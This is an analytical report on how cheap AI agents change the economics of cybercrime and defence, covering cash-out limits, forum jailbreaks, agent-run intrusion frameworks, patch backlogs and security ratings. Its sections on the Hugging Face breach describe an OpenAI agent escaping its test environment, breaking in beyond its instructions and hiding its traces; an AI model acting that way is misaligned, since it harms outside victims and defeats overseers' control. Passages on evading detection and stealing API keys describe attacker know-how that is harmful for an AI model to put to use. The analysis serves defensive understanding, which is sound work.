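Some large companies were exposed through sites that hardly mattered to them. A human thief would have had little reason to spend days on SharkNinja's product support pages. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main ones, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built by separate parts of a business. So even a company that attackers have always wanted to rob may have depended on their limited time, because they looked only at its best-known systems. Minor systems that may be harmless on their own sometimes lead to more important ones.

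The PaperCut victims are harder to classify. Of the 440 servers, 204 belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, 21 to charities, religious groups and other non-profits, and 13 to libraries or archives. Most of these would be poor targets for someone who charged $50 an hour. But GreyNoise thinks this mix of victims probably reflects who buys PaperCut, and human attackers hadn't ignored such places, since earlier criminals had extorted money after breaking into PaperCut servers. With agents, the attacker reached hundreds of these organizations within a week of the advisory, before most would normally have installed the update.

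None of these cases shows what would have happened without AI. Criminals robbed online shops before 2026, and human intruders might eventually have breached some of the hundred sites anyway. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how often intruders broke into similar sites before and after the frameworks appeared, including break-ins the owners never noticed.

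## What still limits attackers once their time is cheap?

The hacker whose agents broke into more than 100 websites in the autumn of 2026 may not have made any money from the break-ins, which cost only about $50 each. A thief who gets in still has to find something valuable, turn it into cash and avoid prison. People who want to cause physical harm face other obstacles. Some of these limits depend on attackers having little time, as much as the limits on hacking did, but others should last much longer.

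### Turning access into money

Someone who steals a bank password can't safely send the money to his own account, because the bank could see where it went and reverse the transfer. He needs a *money mule*, who receives the stolen money and passes it on in a form the bank can't recover. In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley argued that thieves had more passwords than they could use because mules were scarce. Suppose a thief gets into 10 accounts a week and has enough mules to empty 20. If an AI agent gets him into 250, his income will only double unless he recruits more mules.

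Cashing out also holds agents back much more when people have to do work for each victim than when a launderer takes a percentage. In the earlier example, an agent cut the cost of each success from $5,000 to $200. If a launderer takes 40% of the proceeds, the break-even value, or the amount a thief must steal to cover costs, falls 25-fold, from $8,333 to $333. If cashing out instead takes $400 worth of human work per victim, the break-even value falls only ninefold, from $5,400 to $600.

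Cryptocurrency thieves face fewer obstacles because nobody can reverse most transfers, but they still have to hide where the coins came from. Organised groups seem able to do this on a huge scale, given that $75 billion passed through scam-linked accounts. A newcomer with an AI agent lacks these groups' laundering arrangements and may have to pay someone who has them.

Extortionists don't need to find a buyer, because the victim pays them directly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. But victims can refuse to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024, roughly a third less than the year before. An AI agent can write the threats and handle many negotiations at once, but this won't help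 much with victims who have decided not to pay.

Criminals who sell stolen data can also drive down its price by selling too much of it. If they steal ten times as many card numbers and the price falls by 90%, they earn no more than before. But this protects cardholders only weakly, because a thief who breaks even at 0.6 cents a record can tolerate a very large fall in price.

Spammers face a shortage of customers. The 350-million-message campaign that Herley analysed comes from *Spamalytics* (2008), in which Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of a small part of a criminal network and replaced its online pharmacy with a harmless copy. They estimated that the whole network might bring in about $3.5 million a year before costs. Free labour would have helped this business little, because sending the messages already cost almost nothing and hardly anyone wanted the pills.

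Attackers also compete with each other for victims. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked websites that hadn't installed them. Its operators also had a program that deleted other attackers' backdoors from a server. If many people run such systems, each will find fewer servers that nobody else has taken.

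### The view from criminal forums

*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), by Ben Collier and colleagues, argued that people who sell criminal services spend much of their time on dull server maintenance and customer support, and that many get bored and give up. Boredom was therefore another way limited attention protected the public.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied whether AI was changing this. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 AI-related discussions that had begun between November 2022 and December 2025. A program sorted these into topics. Two researchers read about 3,200 of them, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others. They later extended the data to July 10, 2026, and read another 575 discussions.

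The title names two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person could buy or build the AI-run equivalent of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", criminals would use AI to write code and handle routine work, but their business would otherwise stay much the same. The researchers found a little of both, and neither had caused much disruption.

Forum members mostly used AI for things that were already highly automated, such as fake blogs, social media bots and romance scams. Some of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw. Beginners got little benefit from AI coding tools, partly because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and partly because ready-made criminal tools were easier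 to use.

The forums also offer some evidence that models' refusals and filters work. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues concluded that even safeguards that people could get around had made it harder to build a large criminal business on AI.

More members used Claude to write code in 2026, but many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In one typical discussion, members said they supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. Some had begun to use agents for boring administrative tasks, which could weaken the limit that Collier's earlier paper described.

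The researchers advised governments and companies "don't panic". They have good evidence of what ordinary forum members were doing, but it leaves out private groups, and people with a profitable method may keep it to themselves. The researchers replied that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would have started selling tools or guides on the forums.

Sixteen days after the Cambridge researchers' data ended, Autumn-27 published ARTEX, which other people soon copied, modified and sold. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted it, though legitimate testers probably ran some of these. The Cambridge researchers had looked for a market like this and not found one, and ARTEX resembles their stand-alone complex more closely than they expected anything to so soon.

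Their finding about beginners was already in some doubt. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an inexperienced hacker had breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The finding about money has held up better. Reports from the autumn count break-ins and stolen records far more often than they measure income, and cheap tools may bring in many newcomers who can break into a website but don't know how to profit from it. AI has also produced a lot of rubbish. After an October update fixed two flaws in PHP, which many websites run on, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most of them didn't work.

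### Noisy attacks that finish quickly

Attacks run by agents attract attention. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes campaigns investigated by the security company Wiz in which agents tried large numbers of passwords and tested everything they could reach. The agents labelled their work with words such as "pentest" and numbered their tasks. One campaign affected more than a dozen organisations and used over 220 IP addresses against a single target. Blocking addresses did little good, but the campaign's behaviour was easy to recognise.

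Wiz's software flagged many steps of one of these attacks, but the operator still copied private code and passwords and gained administrator control of a group of servers. Alerts can stop a theft only if someone acts on them before the attacker finishes.

We can treat this as a race. Let T be the time an attacker needs and D the average time defenders take to notice and stop an attack. If the chance of stopping it is the same in every minute, the attacker finishes first with probability:

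P = e^(−T/D)

A noisy AI agent is easier to stop than a quiet human intruder only if the noise shortens the defenders' response by a larger factor than automation shortens the attack. Suppose defenders take eight hours on average to stop a quiet human who needs 40 hours. The human has less than a 1% chance of finishing. Now suppose defenders stop a noisy agent in two hours on average, but the agent needs only three hours, as in the fastest intrusions that Microsoft described. The agent has a 22% chance of finishing.

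Some attacks may need much less than three hours. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that an agent took 94 actions against one of Amazon's decoy servers, or about one every eight seconds. An attacker who finished that quickly would have a 90% chance of beating defenders who took two hours on average. Amazon had designed the decoy to look inviting, so most real systems should take longer to attack.

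Automated attacks may not stay easy to notice. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists signs such as very fast decisions and the word "artex" in file names. An attacker can rename files in a minute. Hiding the speed means slowing down, so a thief with one target loses the advantage of being fast, but someone attacking a thousand organisations at once can let each attack take a week.

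Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In their model, defenders have to keep improving detection as attackers improve, whereas removing a dangerous ability from a system protects it against every later attacker. They also prove that detection can't prevent irreversible harm, though this follows almost directly from their assumption that no review can intercept the harmful action. In practice, defenders can sometimes interrupt an attack before the harmful action, but they can't recall data that a thief has already published.

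Defences can also work by making attackers move on to easier targets. Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that the criminal gave up on well-defended systems and moved to "softer targets" (CRN, *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*). This protects well-defended organisations as long as enough easier targets remain. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that agents still rely on known, unfixed problems and exploit them faster and on a larger scale (Mancini, 2026, *Google*).

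It is less clear that careless attackers will go to prison, though they leave plenty of evidence. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that AI tools store users' instructions in files, which Talos researchers have collected from attackers' machines.

Attacking more people should also increase the risk of arrest. If each victim independently gives police a 0.1% chance of catching the attacker, the total risk is 1% with ten victims and 63% with a thousand. But even with many victims, police can't easily arrest someone in a country that won't cooperate. Police also have limited time, so the chance per victim may fall if attacks increase faster than the number of investigators. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz for emergency help had tripled and that similar demand was overwhelming other companies.

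### Paying for the computing

Agents need computing power, which somebody has to pay for. At $4 an attempt, attacking a hundred million websites would cost $400 million. Very small targets are therefore still fairly safe from attackers who have to pay these prices and can't cheaply pick out the most promising ones first. This protection has weakened quickly as models have become cheaper.

Attackers can also charge their AI use to someone else by stealing *access keys*, which companies use to connect their programs to paid AI services. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) summarises a November report from Amazon, which found people using ARTEX to steal such keys and then running their own agents with them. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* says the thieves were looking for keys stored in AI applications that anyone could reach over the internet.

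Amazon discovered this through its network of decoys. According to Moses, the agents' requests to these decoys in October and early November included memory from their operators' campaigns, so the attackers unintentionally revealed to Amazon what they were doing. Decoys show what attackers try to steal, but not how much they get from real victims.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller experiment using decoy computers that contained fake login details for Amazon's cloud. Over six days, one operator stole 53 sets of these details. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use them on the cheapest AI model Amazon sold, probably to check which sets worked.

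If thefts of keys pay for further attacks, computing costs no longer limit a campaign. Let b be the cost of the tokens for one breach, f the share of breaches that yield a working key, and R the amount of computing the thief can use before someone cancels the key. The campaign pays for itself if:

f·R > b

If a breach costs $50 and one in ten yields a key, each key has to provide more than $500 worth of computing for the thefts to fund themselves. A $100 spending limit on every key would prevent that, although the thief would still save some money. A stolen key can also make bans less effective, because the attacker uses an honest customer's account instead of buying a fake one, but it doesn't remove the developer's filters.

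### How many people want to cause serious harm?

Even the system that Otto describes as running without a human at any stage needed someone to set it up. Its settings file included instructions on where to enter access keys. Agents also don't make people want to rob a shop or poison a city, and very few people want to poison a city.

The number of people who want to cause mass harm may matter less than how many of them are able to. Suppose one adult in a million would do it if they could. A country with 50 million adults has 50 such people. If one adult in a thousand has the necessary skill, and skill and motive are unrelated, we would expect only one in 20 such countries to have someone with both. If AI raises the share of people who can do it to one in ten, each country would have about five. These numbers are invented, but they show how the danger can grow a lot even if no more people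 want to cause harm.

One person can also do more damage with a hundred agents than alone, and doesn't need to recruit accomplices who might go to the police. This matters especially for crimes that used to require a group.

Some hackers may be less interested when a machine does the work. Hughes and colleagues found that many newcomers to the forums valued the company of others and the chance to show skill as much as the knowledge, and didn't want to learn from a chatbot. This could reduce hacking for fun, but it is unlikely to affect people who hack for money or revenge.

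### Laboratory work

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to work in a laboratory. They need equipment, materials, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. A failed experiment may take days or weeks, and running more copies of an AI doesn't give them more laboratory benches.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to making viruses. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

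The difference is far too small to show that AI made people less successful. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its success rate at growing cells was 69%, against 55% for the other group. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times was plausible. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for these beginners, but a moderate one is quite possible.

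The trial is less reassuring at the end of 2026, because it tested models from the middle of 2025 and newer ones are much more capable. We can also learn little from it about people who already have laboratory training and may need help with only one or two steps. Still, more than 90% of both groups failed, and a better model can't do the pipetting for them. Automated laboratories could weaken this limit if they accepted orders without checking what customers were making.

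### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI developers. Otto reports that the attack didn't seem aimed at specific targets. Mancini describes it as the first case of OpenAI's models going beyond their instructions and hiding the traces. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of disregarding public safety and not being open about the risks. In response, OpenAI pointed to the technical report it had published on the incident.

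Most of the limits on criminals don't apply to an intrusion like this. The agent didn't need to sell anything, fear of prison couldn't deter it, and its developer paid for the computing. Nobody had to want to attack Hugging Face. Technical barriers and monitoring can still stop such an agent, and its developer has a reason to use them because it could be sued.

Hughes and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which AI systems break loose and take over infrastructure "seem to be science fiction", though they acknowledged that a few unreleased models had escaped from test environments. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of a takeover of infrastructure, but it makes their dismissal look too confident. We can't infer from one incident how often such breaches will happen, but the opportunities for them will grow as companies run more agents with internet access.

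### Which limits should last?

A limit should still hold when agents get cheaper if it depends on something other than the attacker's own labour. The limits below are ranked roughly on that basis, from most to least durable.

| Limit | Why it should last | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Each attempt takes materials, equipment and practical skill | Automated laboratories and better AI coaching |
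| Cash-out and demand | Banks, buyers and victims can refuse to pay | Cryptocurrency, and agents that handle the paperwork |
| Few people want mass harm | Cheap labour doesn't change what people want | More of these people become able to act, and accidents need no motive |
| Detection | Defenders control their own systems and can watch them | Attacks that take minutes, and quieter agents |
| Arrest | More victims leave more evidence | Attackers in countries that won't cooperate, and overworked police |
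| Computing cost | Every attempt uses some computing | Falling prices and stolen access keys |
| Boring administration | People still have to deal with some problems themselves | Agents that already do part of this work |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable. Cash-out ranks above detection because a bank can hold a suspicious payment for days, even if the break-in took only minutes. But the need to cash out limits only attackers who want money. A spy who wants documents, or a saboteur who wants to shut down a hospital, has nothing to cash out, so the victim has to rely on strong barriers and on detecting the attack in time.

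## Do defenders gain as much from cheap effort?

Skilled people on security teams are short of time too, and AI agents can do some of their work as cheaply as they do an attacker's. Defenders also see their own code first. If they remove a flaw before release, criminals can't exploit it and customers don't have to install a patch. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the flawed code was released, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to also train agents to attack the defenders' own systems, to learn which flaws a criminal would exploit first.

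The most hopeful argument is that a program has a limited number of flaws. If defenders find and repair them all, an attacker who keeps searching will find nothing, however little effort the search takes.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turned this argument into a simple model. A program has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither A nor D is more than N, the expected number is:

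S = A · (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can use nine of his, because on average the defender has found only one of them. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use 25. After that, extra effort by both sides favours the defender. If each side finds 90, the attacker can again use only nine, and if each finds all 100, he can use none. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies invading across a border, where a defender with enough troops eventually leaves no gaps.

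Nine usable flaws is still a lot, since an attacker may need only one. To expect one usable flaw, he has to find N/(N − D) flaws. That is two if the defender has found 50 of the 100, ten if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. Most of the defender's benefit therefore comes at the very end of the search.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort yields as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the first assumption understates how well defenders do. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. The second assumption overstates how well defenders do, because programmers keep writing new code, which adds flaws. Defenders can get close to finding every flaw only if they remove flaws faster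 than programmers add them.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody still has to repair it and install the repair. We can add this to the model by supposing that defenders close only a share q of the flaws they find. If both sides find x flaws, the attacker can use:

S = x · (1 − q·x/N)

The number of flaws the attacker can use stops rising when x reaches N/(2q). If q is less than a half, that point is beyond N, so more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. With 100 flaws and q at 40%, the attacker has about ten usable flaws when each side finds ten, and 60 when each side finds them all. Easier searching therefore makes a program safer in the long run only if its users get most of the repairs.

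### Organisations that repair slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations won't gain as much as attackers when tasks take less effort. They use the term *trailing-edge organisations* for those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install security updates. In a British government survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

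This neglect may have been a reasonable risk. Attackers ignored most of these organisations, and a year without an attack gave managers no reason to spend more the next year. The risk grows as soon as attacks take less effort, but improving defences is a long project. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a company has to buy a defensive tool, connect it to systems that are set up differently from any other company's, and make sure that it doesn't interrupt the business.

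Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of a program Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax installed the fix within days but overlooked one old web application. Intruders got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax install fixes automatically and keep an accurate list of its systems, but the company hadn't done so.

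Murphy and Stone accept that one case doesn't prove a trend. The Equifax breach also supports the optimists to some extent, because an AI tool that kept a list of the company's systems would probably have found the forgotten application. But Equifax already knew it needed such a list and lacked the will to make one. Tools that save effort help with that only if they make the job so easy that managers stop putting it off.

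One of their reasons for pessimism is out of date. In August 2025 they wrote that AI models were much worse at modernising old code than at writing new code. Models have improved a great deal since, though a company still has to test the modernised software before it can switch off the old version.

### Finding, repairing and installing

The best evidence on how these tasks compare comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

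Anthropic also searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities. The maintainers of these programs are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
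| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unrepaired tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived.

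The work slows down at two points where it depends on people. Anthropic sent well over half of its reports straight to maintainers, but a security specialist first had to reproduce each of the other flaws and write a report. Anthropic says this review limits how many flaws it can report. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. A maintainer then has to write or check a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

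This is a recent change. In 2025 Murphy and Stone wrote that fixing flaws was not what held up security. They cited a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products. The team said that makers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws it found within its deadline of about three months. Makers could meet that deadline when the reports came from a few experts, but a model can find flaws much faster than those experts.

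Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. We can't compare the two rates directly, because we don't know how many programmers were involved or how difficult the flaws were, but a thirtyfold difference is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

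The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some of them may be false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that maintainers made quietly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

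Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that in September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that the company was asking people to trust numbers without seeing the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) later explained that some totals had fallen because many of the reported flaws were duplicates. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact counts, but the critics agree with Anthropic that maintainers have repaired only a small share of the flaws it found.

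A repair then has to reach the computers that need it, which Anthropic's count doesn't cover. There is little recent data on how quickly owners install repairs, but in the British survey, only 32% of businesses even had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Waiting two weeks to install a patch used to be fairly safe, because criminals needed time to turn the patch into an exploit. Suppose an owner installs patches after 30 days and criminals take three weeks to write an exploit. The owner is exposed for nine days. If an AI agent writes the exploit in one day, the owner is exposed for 29 days and would have to install patches within ten days to be as safe as before. An owner whose software updates itself within hours is hardly affected.

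Defenders' discoveries can make this worse for owners who are slow to install patches, because attackers have more patches to study. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. That gives attackers five times as many clues to use against anyone who delays installing it, though it doesn't mean five times the work for owners, who can install all the patches at once.

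### Too few people to call

Organisations that fail to prevent an attack often need outside specialists to remove the intruder and work out what happened. Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that a sharp increase in attacks would cause a shortage of these specialists, leaving victims who finally decided to spend money on security with nobody to hire, and this was happening by October 2026.

On October 29 the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year, its chief executive told Reuters. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches that month, with many putting the rise at between 30% and 100% (BNN Bloomberg, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026). Requests to Google's Wiz had tripled. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked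 up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes a man who took calls from victims all weekend and found that the response firms he rang were full. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, points out that not every security company reports such a strain.

A 30% rise in cases can be enough to cause long delays. Suppose an investigator handles one case at a time, is busy 70% of the time, and gets new cases at random. In the simplest model of a queue, a victim waits on average about 2.3 times the length of a case before the investigator starts on theirs. If cases increase by 30%, the investigator is busy 91% of the time and the wait grows to about ten times the length of a case. If they increase by 50%, cases arrive faster than the investigator can finish them, and the queue keeps growing. A large firm can shorten waits by sharing cases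 among its investigators, but its queue will also keep growing if cases arrive faster than they can finish them.

Some cases also take more people. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) cites an executive at Palo Alto Networks who said that investigations one consultant could once have handled now needed teams of five to 20. If each case needs at least five people, a firm with 100 investigators can run at most 20 at once, instead of 100.

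Defenders created part of this work themselves by finding flaws. Researchers had used AI to find the PHP flaws that set off October's rush of supposed exploits, and some European governments took sites offline as a precaution. Security firms then spent days helping worried customers check whether they were exposed. Sabin quotes the head of one threat intelligence team as saying that the number of people needed for defence was becoming "entirely untenable".

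Security firms are turning to AI to speed up investigations, which should help. Until it does, the shortage will probably hurt unprepared organisations most. Sygnia could not take on new clients, and an organisation that has never thought much about security is unlikely to already be a security firm's client.

### A model that refused to help the victim

An OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The case shows both how much AI can help a victim and how a developer's safeguards can get in the way. Hugging Face's own AI system detected the intrusion, and the company wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events that the attacker had left.

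Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to investigate the incident with leading commercial models. This meant giving them large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. This let the company finish in hours a job that would normally have taken days, without sending the stolen login details to anyone else.

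At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that it was an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a test of hacking ability. Commercial safeguards therefore stopped Hugging Face's investigators after OpenAI's precautions had failed to contain the model.

The refusals probably did little harm in this case. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but its business is hosting open-weight models, so few companies are better placed to switch to one. A hospital under attack might have had no other model to use and nobody who could set one up.

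People drew different lessons from the case. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. But Hugging Face wrote in its own account that the case "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises having a capable model ready to run before an attack.

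The company's more modest conclusion is the better one. The case shows that filters can delay defenders, but removing them for everyone would also give criminals any capabilities that the strongest closed models have and open ones lack. A developer can hinder defenders less by checking who they are. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in October that qualifying security professionals could apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks. This suits a company with a security team that applies in advance, but an organisation that first considers applying during an attack will face the same filters as the attacker.

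### Which organisations come out ahead?

Abundant effort should help defenders more than attackers where the people who find a flaw can also repair it and install the repair on every affected computer. The more these tasks depend on separate, busy people, the longer attackers have to exploit the flaw.

| Organisation | Who repairs its software | How repairs reach its computers | Whom cheap effort probably helps more |
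|---|---|---|---|
| Large online service that writes its own code | Its own engineers | The same engineers install them | Defenders, once they have searched most of the code |
| Small firm that uses only self-updating software | The software's makers | Automatically | Defenders, if the makers keep up |
| Well-staffed company that relies on volunteers' software | Volunteers | Staff install them quickly | Unclear, because repairs may arrive late |
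| Organisation with old systems and few staff | Various suppliers | Someone installs them when there is time | Attackers |
| Factory with equipment whose maker has closed | Nobody | They don't | Attackers |

This ranking is a judgement based on the model and on how fast different groups have made repairs. It would be better to compare how often each kind of organisation was breached before and after agents became cheap, but the reports from autumn 2026 don't allow that. Even the large online service may be worse off for a while if it has found many flaws but not yet repaired them.

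A firm's size doesn't fully determine its row. A small firm can move from the fourth row to the second without hiring anyone if it pays a supplier to run its email and accounts on software that updates itself. It then depends on the supplier's security, and the attack on ConnectWise gave state hackers a possible route to many such customers at once.

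## How can safeguards be tested and rebuilt for attackers who do not tire?

A firm that outsources its email or buys a card reader has to judge how well someone else's product resists attack. Security ratings usually measure how much effort an attacker would need, just as a safe's rating measures how many minutes it should resist a burglar. When that effort becomes easier to supply, evaluators have to recalculate the ratings.

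### Ratings based on effort

Common Criteria (2022) is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score each attack on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product, and equipment it requires. A higher total means a harder attack.

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, lists the range of points for most of these factors. An attack scores 1 for time if it takes less than a week and 19 if it takes more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team with several kinds of expert. Knowledge of the product runs from 0 to 11, and opportunity for access from 0 to 10.

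AI agents mainly lower the scores for time and expertise. An attack that takes several experts more than six months scores 27 on these two factors. The same attack scores 1 if an agent lets a layman do it in under a week.

A drop like this has already happened on practice problems. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, reused hacking challenges from an earlier study. People in that study almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no hacking knowledge. Nobody was defending the systems, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks that have to avoid notice.

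An agent can also lower the knowledge score if it can work out a secret design from the finished product, as Mythos Preview did with some closed-source software. It has much less effect on access and equipment, because it does not provide the hour alone with a device or the laboratory microscope that an attack might require.

These scores matter because a product certified under Common Criteria against "basic" attackers may have flaws that the evaluators know about but that only a more capable attacker could use. An agent can turn a basic attacker into a more capable one, and GlobalPlatform notes that owners often can't update smartcards.

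The Common Criteria scheme can accommodate agents. Its guidance is that tools may substitute for time, and that evaluators should then assume the attacker uses the easier combination. An evaluator can therefore treat an agent as ordinary equipment and rescore the attack. The danger comes from old certificates that nobody has rescored.

A single total score can also hide how far an attack will spread. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, which roughly separates one-time effort from effort per target. But it then adds the two scores. An attack that takes months to discover and a minute to repeat can get a similar total to one that is easy to discover but slow on every card, even though the first threatens far more cards. Publishing both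 scores would be safer.

### Which stages of an attack become cheaper?

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that AI's main danger in hacking is that it could sharply reduce the cost of the expensive stages of an attack. They proposed tracking those costs as economists track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks. For each attack, testers identify the expensive stages and measure how much cheaper a model makes them.

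To find which stages of an attack require the most effort, ten security experts at Google estimated the effort needed to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. On average, building the attack tools accounted for 36% of that effort, studying the target for 19%, and the final stage, such as stealing the data, for 18%. Installing the attacker's software on the victim's machines accounted for only 3%.

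If stage i takes a share wᵢ of the original cost and AI makes it kᵢ times cheaper, the new cost as a share of the old one is:

w₁/k₁ + w₂/k₂ + … + wₙ/kₙ

If AI made building the tools free, the attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If studying the target also became free, the attack would cost 45% as much. In the earlier example, the cost per target fell 25-fold, from $100 to $4. To reach 4% of the original cost, nearly every stage has to become much cheaper. A model that is excellent at one stage can therefore lower the cost of an attack less than a fairly good model that can carry out every stage.

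The survey is a limited guide to ordinary crime. The experts studied attacks that somebody thought were worth a great deal of work, such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and WannaCry, which spread ransomware around the world. When the target is a small online shop, the biggest task may be finding the shop and deciding whether it has anything to steal. Rodriguez and colleagues' method would be more useful here if someone repeated it with low-effort attacks on unimportant targets.

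Their test results are out of date, since they used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved only 11 of 50 challenges. But their emphasis on cost is still unusual. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly recommended that tests of AI hacking include economic measures and more realistic attackers.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

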